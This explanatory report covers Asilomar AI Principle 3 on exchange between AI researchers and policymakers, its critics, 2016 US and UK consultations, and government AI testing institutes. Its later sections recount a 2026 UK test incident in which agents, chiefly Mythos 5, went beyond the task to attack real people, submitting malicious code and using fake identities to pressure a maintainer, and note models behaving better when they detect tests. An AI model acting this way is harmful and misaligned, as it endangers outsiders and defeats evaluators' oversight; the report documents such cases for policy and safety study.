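# Asilomar AI Principle 3: the science-policy link between AI researchers and policymakers

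## What the principle says, and what its authors and critics made of it

The science-policy link is the third of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of short guidelines for the research and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, drew them up at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. In the FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), Principle 3 reads in full: "There should be constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers." Policymakers are ordinarily the legislators, ministers, regulators and officials who make or carry out public policy.

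The principle has no legal force. Governments have since set up bodies that bring them into regular contact with AI researchers, including AI safety institutes, whose technical staff test advanced models, but the principle did not lead to most of them. Still, the argument between FLI and its critics over the principle's wording is about the same relationship, namely what researchers should tell governments and how much say researchers should get in return.

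### The conference and the drafting

FLI's founders in 2014 included the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Viktoriya Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. FLI held its first AI conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme of the sequel at Asilomar, which had two and a half days of talks and panels after a workshop for researchers with FLI grants. The sponsors included Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Most speakers came from universities and from companies such as Google, Facebook and OpenAI. The main programme lists only two speakers with a government or intergovernmental affiliation: Jason Matheny of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and Irakli Beridze of UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice. Both sat on the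 policy panel on the last morning. Researchers therefore wrote the principle about their dealings with policymakers largely among themselves, although governments had already begun to consult them, as the White House did in 2016.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the list was developed. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it. They merged overlapping items into draft principles, surveyed the attendees before the meeting, and revised the draft heavily based on the answers. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the draft, added several principles and reworded others, sometimes leaving competing versions of the same principle. In a final survey, all attendees indicated how far they supported each version. FLI kept 23 principles, each supported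 by at least 90% of the participants.

Some later accounts greatly overstate the size of that group. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018), a critique for the Federation of German Scientists, puts attendance at almost 1,000, and *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), by the Canadian scholars Blue and Hogan, puts it at more than 1,000. But Conn names just over 150 people, and IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director took part, also gives 150. The larger figures probably confuse attendees with signatories, since by the German group's count more than 1,000 scientists signed the principles within six weeks. The 90% threshold therefore records agreement among some 150 invited people, not among the thousands who later signed the finished list without a vote on the wording of any one principle.

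### What the sentence leaves open

FLI did not define "AI researchers". Principle 4 refers to "researchers and developers of AI", and Principle 5 to teams that develop AI systems, so a strict reader could take Principle 3 to cover only scientists and not the companies that build and sell AI products. FLI's own usage suggests a broader meaning, since its *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists "AI research leaders" at DeepMind, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI among the supporters. Under that meaning, an official could satisfy Principle 3 by talking only to the head of a laboratory whose employer faces regulation, and never to a professor with no stake in a product.

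"Constructive" and "healthy" are also vague. FLI did not specify how to measure either, how often the two sides should meet, on what subjects, or whether in public. The phrase "there should be" does not identify who is responsible for the exchange, so it is unclear who has failed if there is none. Gizmodo Australia, reporting on the new principles, read this one as an admonition to AI developers to keep up a healthy dialogue with policymakers, but a legislator could just as well read it as a duty to consult.

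Some of this looseness may have been deliberate. Aguirre told Gizmodo Australia that he hoped people would interpret "beneficial intelligence", in Principle 1, in many ways. He was not speaking of Principle 3, but when nine in ten people from different professions must agree to a list, its wording will tend to be open to different readings. Bartosch and colleagues saw this as a problem because the principles contain many undefined terms that somebody will have to define before the principles can be used, and FLI did not settle who has the right to define them.

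### How FLI used the principle

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published little on Principle 3 alone. Its *FLI February, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced a weekly series that would look at each principle in depth. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists 13 posts on single principles, but none of their titles points to Principle 3. The nearest is a post on Principle 4, *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017), which mentions governments in passing. In it, the philosopher Susan Schneider warned that some governments might not follow norms of transparency and cooperation. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, said ethicists and manufacturers could build trust by each stating what information they need for their work and asking what the other needs. His description would also fit healthy exchange with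 policymakers quite well, though he did not apply it to them. He also wanted the principle to continue with a next step.

The main text on Principle 3 is *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark, 2017), an op-ed of 27 July by three FLI writers. It started from a speech on 15 July in which Musk told US state governors, at a meeting of the National Governors Association, that AI was a danger to civilisation as a whole. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reported the speech as a call for swift and decisive government intervention. The op-ed said that journalists had overlooked what Musk wanted a regulator to do. The regulator would first "gain insight into the status of AI activity", then make rules once it understood the situation. The op-ed quoted Principle 3 in full, alongside four others, as directly related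 to that proposal.

The writers reasoned that regulation usually follows an accident, but that AI is developing so fast, and could have such large effects, that many people would rather plan ahead. Researchers, they said, disagree about how great the risk is and when it might arise, and some fear that regulation would be misguided or would hand an advantage to companies abroad, but few would call the risk zero. In the writers' view, officials hardly discussed the subject. They expected automated vehicles to eliminate millions of jobs, which would affect nearly every governor in Musk's audience, yet the issue rarely came up in politics. They therefore thought it made sense to inform officials before arguing over whether regulation was good or bad. They added that this "can't be left to a small group of researchers", because the problems threaten society as a whole.

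This was a milder Musk than the one the governors heard. In the transcript that the e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview* reproduces, he argued that competition prevents any single company from slowing down, and that regulators must therefore be able to make all of them pause until the regulators are convinced that it is safe to go on. When some governors doubted the wisdom of regulating a technology still in development, as NPR (2017) reported, Musk replied that insight came first, and then that "once there is awareness, people will be extremely afraid." For him, finding out was a step towards control. (The remark about insight was also less overlooked than the op-ed suggested, since GeekWire reported it as well, and by 4 August *Fortune* had run a piece by Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*.)

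Musk and the FLI writers also differed on how officials should learn about AI. Musk wanted an agency that would investigate for itself. The FLI writers spoke of "helping our policy-makers understand" AI, including how more research on AI safety could help. An agency with its own experts can check what researchers and companies tell it. Officials who rely on others to teach them have to trust what they are told, including on matters such as research funding, where those teaching them have something to gain. Both arrangements count as exchange under Principle 3.

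In August 2018, after California's legislature had endorsed all 23 principles in a unanimous resolution, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned to Principle 3, this time citing it by number, and held that the vote highlighted the value of exchange between researchers and policymakers. The vote is weak evidence of that value, because the legislators approved a text that others had finished more than a year and a half earlier, and nothing in FLI's account shows that they questioned its authors or changed its wording. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a later resolution from the California Legislature, reprints the principle unchanged.

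### Whether researchers and governments stand on one level

The Federation of German Scientists objects to Principle 3 because, as Bartosch and colleagues argued, the legislature and the executive in a democracy are not on an equal level with groups of scientists or industry representatives. They argued that voters and their representatives must legitimise the objectives, and that the state must be able to punish those who break the rules, working with other states when the matter crosses borders. They also doubted more broadly that voluntary agreements among researchers could control AI at all, given that profit and national security shape much of what researchers work on. The Federation does not object to scientists speaking up in politics, and traces its own origin to a public warning by eighteen scientists in 1957 against nuclear armament.

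The objection reads too much into the sentence. Two parties can exchange views without having equal authority, as when a minister hears from a hundred scientists and then decides alone. The op-ed also looked forward to "constructive regulation in the future", which assumes that governments will make rules, and its remark about small groups of researchers is close to the German group's own position. The complaint about an omission still stands, because none of the 23 principles assigns decisions about AI to an elected body. Gizmodo Australia noted at the time that the list neither called for government oversight nor provided for enforcement.

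*Research Principles*, a lawyer's commentary on AI ethics, argues that the exchange runs both ways, so policymakers, including government regulators, have a rightful place in it, and the principle therefore presupposes some form of government regulation. It also reads the principle as advising officials against legislating without first informing themselves. The commentary is right that the exchange runs both ways, but the wording permits the inference about regulation without requiring it, because governments also talk to researchers to fund them, buy from them, or decide that no rules are needed.

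The same commentary warns researchers that an adversarial relationship with regulators would double or triple the cost of compliance. Blue and Hogan object to this picture of good relations. They argue that cooperation does not in itself make an exchange of views healthy, since conflict and differing opinions also play a significant part in making policy. They also doubt that policymakers should be expected to align with the interests of industry. Their concern is close to what scholars of regulation call capture, in which an advisory or regulatory body comes to serve the interests of those it should inform on or oversee.

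Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Principle 3, because Blue and Hogan treat Principles 3 and 4 together as a call for a culture of cooperation that includes policymakers. Principle 3 calls only for exchange, and the word "cooperation" comes from Principle 4, which covers researchers and developers but not policymakers. A hostile parliamentary hearing is an exchange, and arguably a constructive one if it draws out facts a company would rather have kept to itself. Still, "healthy" does suggest good manners, and the lawyer's commentary shows how readily a sympathetic reader takes it as advice to avoid conflict.

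### The precedent of 1975

Blue and Hogan's larger argument is historical. Asilomar was already the name of a way of governing science, and Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* reports that FLI chose the venue deliberately. The earlier meeting dealt with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments, fearing they might create new pathogens. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that researchers everywhere observed the halt. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar to decide whether to lift it. Most were scientists, but Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, also counts company and government agency representatives, and 16 journalists. The participants recommended that the work continue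 under safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the field, required its grant recipients to follow the resulting guidelines.

People concerned with AI had studied this case before 2017. Grace, who attended FLI's conference, wrote her report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, to find lessons in the episode for those preparing for AI. The case has obvious appeal as an example of a science-policy link because researchers raised the alarm themselves, proposed specific precautions, and gave them to a public agency that could enforce them. The FLI conference produced nothing so specific, and no agency was waiting to receive its results.

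Blue and Hogan still consider the 1975 meeting a poor model, because those who develop a technology decide which questions about it are open, and the public and its regulators receive the answers. Grace's account supports them on one important point, since the organisers explicitly excluded human genetic engineering and military uses from the discussion. The scientists' agreement did not settle the matter outside science. Time's *Doomsday* describes scare headlines after the meeting and Senate hearings under Edward Kennedy two months later. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts some five years of hearings, town meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary, concludes that such self-regulation may secure scientists' autonomy in the short run but has eventually led to distrust.

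Another reading of those five years supports Blue and Hogan's defence of conflict better than it supports their picture of a passive public. Legislators and townspeople did take part in the exchange, loudly and after the conference, and many scientists disliked it. According to Quartz, Berg came to think that public debate had encouraged responsible discussion.

Berg also supplied what may be the most serious objection to applying the model to AI. He urged scientists from publicly funded institutions, in a passage quoted by Blue and Hogan, to find common cause with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field it is too late. Most researchers on recombinant DNA in the 1970s worked in public institutions. Many of the leading speakers at Asilomar in 2017 worked for the companies that were building AI, and Principle 3 does not distinguish them from other researchers.

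Blue and Hogan are less reliable on the 2017 conference itself. They name Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among those conspicuously absent, but Conn lists her in the group photograph. They also write that much of the meeting centred on the permissibility of innovation, ways around regulation and the inevitability of superintelligence, but the programme includes a morning on updating legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI, with speakers from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. Their point about access is better supported. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes the institute's conferences as invite-only, and the AI researcher Bill Hibbard complained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that he and two like-minded colleagues could have argued for a strong principle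 of transparency if they had been invited.

### Four questions for the later cases

Neither FLI nor its critics offered a way to tell a healthy exchange from an unhealthy one. This report therefore uses four questions of its own, drawn from these disputes, to assess the cases that follow.

- Who speaks for the researchers? University scientists, company staff and campaigners can all claim the title, and they do not want the same things from government.
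- Who appoints and pays them? An adviser who depends on a company, or on the minister who receives the advice, may have reason to hold back.
- What information passes in each direction? Officials may see only what a developer chooses to show, or they may be able to examine a model themselves. Researchers, for their part, may or may not learn what a government intends to do with their findings.
- Who decides, and who publishes? The German objection loses much of its force where elected governments keep the decision, but outsiders can only compare that decision with the advice behind it if somebody has the right to publish the advice.

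## How AI researchers and governments were in contact, 2016 to 2021

The White House began asking AI researchers what the government should know eight months before the Asilomar conference. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, consulted the public through the summer of 2016, and a subcommittee of officials used the results to write a report that October. The report included a plan for keeping the government informed about progress in AI, but most of the people responsible for it left office three months later.

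### The White House consultation of 2016

In May 2016 the White House set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence to coordinate federal agencies, give technical and policy advice, and monitor AI in industry, research and government. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists members from 20 departments and agencies, from the Department of Labor to the Central Intelligence Agency, and from seven offices that serve the president. All the members were officials, although one co-chair, Ed Felten, was a computer scientist on loan from Princeton.

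AI researchers and US officials were in contact partly through five public workshops that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held with universities and other bodies in 2016. The first, in Seattle on 24 May, covered law and governance, and the last, in New York on 7 July, covered social and economic effects. The other three covered social good in Washington, emerging topics in Palo Alto, and safety and control in Pittsburgh. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington one online.

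Dario Amodei, first author of the new paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at Pittsburgh. The National Science and Technology Council reprinted the paper's list of ways a cleaning robot might go wrong, such as disabling its own vision so that it finds no messes. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, advised developers to list possible bad outcomes and write a specialised test for each. The council recommended that federal agencies verify the AI systems they use for important decisions about individuals, but it did not ask the same of developers in general.

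OSTP also issued a request for information, inviting written comments from the public, and had received 161 responses when it closed on 22 July. The respondents included individuals, academics and researchers, nonprofits and companies (Felten and Lyons, 2016). OSTP published the comments on 6 September, five weeks before the report, so outsiders could compare them with the government's conclusions. The council found a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time", and it advised officials to start with existing rules. That consensus is weak evidence for the policy, since the commenters were self-selected and included companies that regulation would have affected.

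The researchers' interests also show in what they said about funding. Officials heard repeated calls for more public funding of AI research, and the council recommended that the government prioritise basic and long-term work. Wright and Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report*, highlighted that recommendation as being of particular interest to computing researchers. Their organisation, the Computing Community Consortium, had co-hosted the Washington workshop and answered the request for information. But the council's advice also had an economic basis. Economists argue that companies underinvest in basic research because one firm pays for it and everyone benefits, and the White House's own economic advisers had argued for doubling or tripling research investment.

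### What the government asked to know

The council's chapter on monitoring progress concerned general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. Officials had asked researchers at the workshops how a government could recognise that general AI was getting close. Some suggested watching for success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot doing all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others expected separate AI methods to merge into one, or pointed to specific technical problems, most often transfer learning. In transfer learning, a system applies what it has learned on one task to another, so a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to write poetry in Russian.

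Three recommendations followed. The subcommittee should report regularly to senior administration officials on such milestones and consider reporting to the public "when appropriate". The government should monitor AI in other countries. Industry should keep the government updated on its general progress, including how likely it was to reach milestones soon.

The request to industry was voluntary. The council did not say how often companies should report or in what form, and it proposed no way to verify what they reported. It warned that monitoring could become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. It also urged agencies that regulate AI products to recruit senior technical experts and make more use of schemes that lend university staff to government, which would have given officials experts of their own to consult.

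In the covering letter, John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad intelligence comparable to that of humans within 20 years. The council said this matched the consensus of private-sector experts. Yet its own chapter on monitoring cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, only four years after the end of that period. The council fairly called those predictions highly uncertain, but such uncertainty is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely". As of late 2026, halfway through the 20 years, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

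The forecast mattered for policy because the council held that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on what the government did at the time. It reasoned that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified. Regular monitoring was the safeguard in case the forecast proved wrong, so this approach depended heavily on the monitoring continuing.

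### After January 2017

Donald Trump succeeded Barack Obama on 20 January 2017, and Holdren, Smith and Felten left. OSTP's staff fell from about 135 under Obama to about 45. The office had no permanent director for almost two years, until the Senate confirmed the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier on 2 January 2019. Terah Lyons, the subcommittee's executive secretary, became the first executive director of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had helped found. OSTP had discussed AI more than any other White House office, but it had already lost the people who led that work when three FLI writers complained in July 2017 that officials hardly discussed AI.

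Some contact between researchers and the government continued under the new president. In May 2018 the White House invited companies and academics to a summit on AI for American industry and created a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of senior officials, with the 2016 subcommittee working under it. That September officials asked for public comments on the federal plan for AI research. A January 2021 law required the Department of Commerce to establish a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which gave outside experts a formal advisory role. The government's internal structure therefore survived the change of president better than its relationships with researchers, and the new officials had to build their own contacts.

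### Hearings in Washington and London

Congress took up the subject seven weeks after the White House report. On 30 November 2016, Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing that his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* describes as the first in Congress devoted solely to AI. Cruz invited five witnesses, but according to Route Fifty (2016) four testified: Moore, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Cruz and other members worried about whether the United States would keep its lead, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016).

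Brockman came closest to the idea of a science-policy link. He asked the White House subcommittee to meet companies regularly to track progress. He also asked the government to say which aspects of progress it needed to understand, so that OpenAI and its peers would know what to monitor in their own work. He wanted the government to gather its own information too, and to run or support public contests. His example was the self-driving car races run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 the best car completed seven miles of a 150-mile desert course, and in 2007 six of eleven teams finished a harder urban course. Such contests let officials see what a technology can do, but only for the systems that developers choose to enter.

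Brockman was more reassuring about openness than the White House had been. He told the senators that industry laboratories were "publishing everything they discover" and held back only the details of their products. That distinction no longer applied once the large models that came out of research became the products. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or how it had trained the model.

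The other witnesses asked mainly for support. Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, recommended public investment in research, easier access to government data, and joint work by governments, industry and civil society on ethical guidelines, possibly followed by formal industry standards. Moore (2016) warned that universities were losing the professors who train AI experts, and suggested multiyear "star grants" for the top 100 researchers. Both men knew the field well, and the shortage Moore described was real, but a senator would have learned little from these requests about whether AI companies needed supervision.

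The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held a longer inquiry into robotics and AI in the same year, taking evidence from university researchers and from companies including Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It published its report on 12 October 2016, the same day the White House published its own. The committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector, but wanted scrutiny of the ethical and legal questions to begin at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to advise the government on regulation. The commission's members would include computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers. Ministers did not set it up, and in November 2017 they announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body within government.

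### Legislatures take up the principles

The California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) expresses support for the 23 Asilomar principles as "guiding values" for the development of AI and for related public policy. The resolution had 73 sponsors. The Assembly adopted it on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August. The Assembly adopted a nearly identical text, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023, but the Senate referred it to its judiciary committee nine days later and never adopted it.

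ACR 96 binds nobody outside the legislature. As a concurrent resolution, it records an opinion of the two houses but is not a statute. It gives no agency a task or a budget, and a company that ignores the principles breaks no law. It also doesn't require legislators to consult researchers before they vote on AI. The only duty in its text was for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author.

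It is also doubtful that the members read the list closely. The Assembly passed ACR 96 on its consent calendar, which is for business that nobody expects to contest, and no organisation registered support or opposition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis that the principles aim to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, but none of the 23 principles mentions profits. The committee also listed a bill for a state working group that would have reported to the legislature on AI, and another for a state office to guide agencies' use of it. Either would have done more to promote exchange between experts and officials than a resolution could, but both had stalled by the committee's hearing.

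In 2021 FLI's Anthony Aguirre cited the science-policy link by name in testimony to Vermont legislators. FLI's *Comments on Draft 1.4* (Brown and Gutierrez, 2022) answered a request from the Vermont House, and from Representative Lucy Rogers in particular, for specific comments on a bill to create an AI commission. The memorandum refers to the draft by page and line, and one comment concerns an inventory of the automated decision systems that the state uses. The policymakers had their own text and asked outsiders to criticise it, the reverse of what had happened in California. However, Brown was FLI's director of policy, so the legislators were hearing from an advocacy group and not necessarily from people who build AI.

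The bill became law in 2022 as the Vermont General Assembly's *Act No. 132 (H.410)*. The act created a Division of Artificial Intelligence to review all AI that the state government develops, uses or buys, and an advisory council for the division's director. Under the Vermont Statutes, the council must consult relevant national bodies, including the federal advisory committee that Congress had provided for in 2021, so asking experts about AI became part of some state officials' job. The section that establishes the council expires on 30 June 2027. FLI's memorandum does not show how far its comments changed the act.

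### Who spoke, and who could check

The 2016 consultation was open to anyone, but a few people appeared repeatedly. Horvitz gave a keynote at the Washington workshop, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop and testified in the Senate. Moore spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop, which his university hosted, and also testified in the Senate. People in university posts could also have ties to industry. Moore had been a vice president at Google, and Brockman told senators that 10 to 20% of the staff Moore hired might take leave to work in industry or found a company. Horvitz also co-chaired the Partnership on AI, but he made clear that he was speaking for Microsoft.

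Elected governments kept the decisions in all these cases, which answers much of the German scientists' objection to Principle 3. The process was also open by the standards of government advice, since anyone could read the comments to OSTP and the witnesses' statements. The exception was the monitoring of milestones, which the public would hear about only if officials thought it appropriate.

Most of the contact was occasional. A workshop or a hearing lasts a day, and the experts have no obligation to advise officials afterwards when the technology changes. The White House subcommittee was a standing body, but its members were officials, and the outsiders it relied on had no lasting role. The Commons committee had proposed a commission to solve this problem.

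A standing body would still have had to accept much that it couldn't check. In 2016 officials could read published research, watch contests and question witnesses, but they could not have used these to find out what a company's unreleased system could do. They would have needed access to the system and staff able to test it, and the US government had no institute for that purpose until late 2023.

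## Government institutes that test AI models

The United Kingdom and the United States each announced a government institute for testing advanced AI models in early November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Until then, officials had learned about unreleased systems mainly from the people who built them, as in the White House consultation of 2016. An AI safety institute employs its own researchers, who can give a model a task, repeat it many times and read a record of what the model did at each step. They still need the developer's permission to use an unreleased model, and much of the dispute over these institutes is about that permission.

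### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It opened later that year as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) to stress crime and national security. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers fund it and answer for it in Parliament. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Some of its staff came from the companies whose models they now test, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

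AISI gets access to models by agreement. Several companies said at Bletchley Park that they would let governments test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading laboratories had not yet done so. That November the UK and US institutes published the results of a joint test they had run on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. AISI now describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" of the developers, who let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. With the filters on, a model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers would learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the filters.

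The institute tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, how well their safeguards hold, and whether they can carry out long tasks on their own. It also tests alignment, or whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. AISI tested the alignment of three Anthropic models, including a then-unreleased version of Opus 4.5, in simulated scenarios. The technical report *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods and covers four models. Some of the institute's research does not depend on a large company's cooperation. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of freely downloadable protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

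AISI gives developers the findings on their own models and informs the rest of government, but it publishes only a selection. In its first published results, in May 2024, it referred to five models by the names of colours, so readers could not tell which company had made each one. It has since named many of the models it tests, but it still withholds details that could help an attacker or expose a trade secret.

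Developers do not have to act on the results of tests by the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The government founded the institute without an act of Parliament and said in its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that it would not be a regulator. AISI can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but the company decides whether to release it. The German critics of Principle 3 wanted elected bodies to make such decisions, but an institute of this kind only gives those bodies better information.

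### The US centre and the international network

The US AI Safety Institute opened within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed it to assess the risks and capabilities of their models, according to Decrypt's *OpenAI and Anthropic Open Up to US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its job is now to develop voluntary standards, test models for security risks, and serve as the industry's main government contact for such testing. It also assesses foreign models, and has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

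Like CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, examines unreleased models. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it does so more thoroughly than the public knew. He considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models. If he is right, the most important contact between US officials and AI researchers has moved from CAISI, a civilian institute that publishes some of its work, to an intelligence agency that publishes very little.

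Ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched an international network of government AI testing institutes in November 2024. They run the same tests on the same models, including in different languages, and compare results to see how much the testing method affects the score. In late 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no power over developers or its own members.

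### The UK test incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent has to solve a problem, such as finding protected data. It had completed 122 runs on them using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August.

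The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only the vigilance of individuals had prevented it.

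Much of the report concerns the institute's own mistakes. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, and did not reconsider this soon enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the activity went on for up to three days before the alarm was raised. Some of the task prompts contained an error that led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. That error does not fully explain the conduct, since Mythos 5 also acted outside the permitted limits in runs where it had everything it needed. Hands-on testing carries a risk to outsiders that hearings and written consultations do not, and in this case the government body created part of that risk.

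Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to notify the users involved. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched its old records for similar behaviour and had soon scanned about 40,000 of them, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. Anthropic's first response was more guarded. It called for a wider conversation about testing AI agents safely and said it would investigate, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

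Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that on 30 July it had reported three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations. For these cases, it initially gave METR eight weeks of access to transcripts and employees, and allowed the employees to share confidential information.

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the UK incident on 23 October. The institute's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the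 worst. They advise other testers not to excuse bad behaviour just because a model says it believes it is in a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the records of all nine runs and studied the most serious one in detail. Anthropic called its own model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic and AISI both confirmed that they had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, conditions that Anthropic's customers do not normally get.

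Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the scenario, but their output more often mentioned that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. The cause matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test may behave badly in use. Officials who had only the developer's account, as in 2016, might not have learned of this disagreement.

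### The US framework for early access

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Department of Commerce used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

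*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes these events and treats the result as licensing in practice. That seems fair, because CAISI belongs to the department that forced the withdrawal. A developer thinking of refusing a "voluntary" test has to consider what else the department might do.

In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government was withholding information about how the framework works. A month later, VandeHei wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not find out why officials kept it quiet. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous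 or for another reason, such as a quarrel with the company or a wish to help its rival.

### The cryptography dispute

The other important case of 2026 began when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working independently, discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography on which the internet relies while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

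The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to VandeHei, they and, to a lesser extent, Google informed the NSA and CAISI, and the matter stayed secret from the summer until December. On 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the change in their own systems to the first half of 2027.

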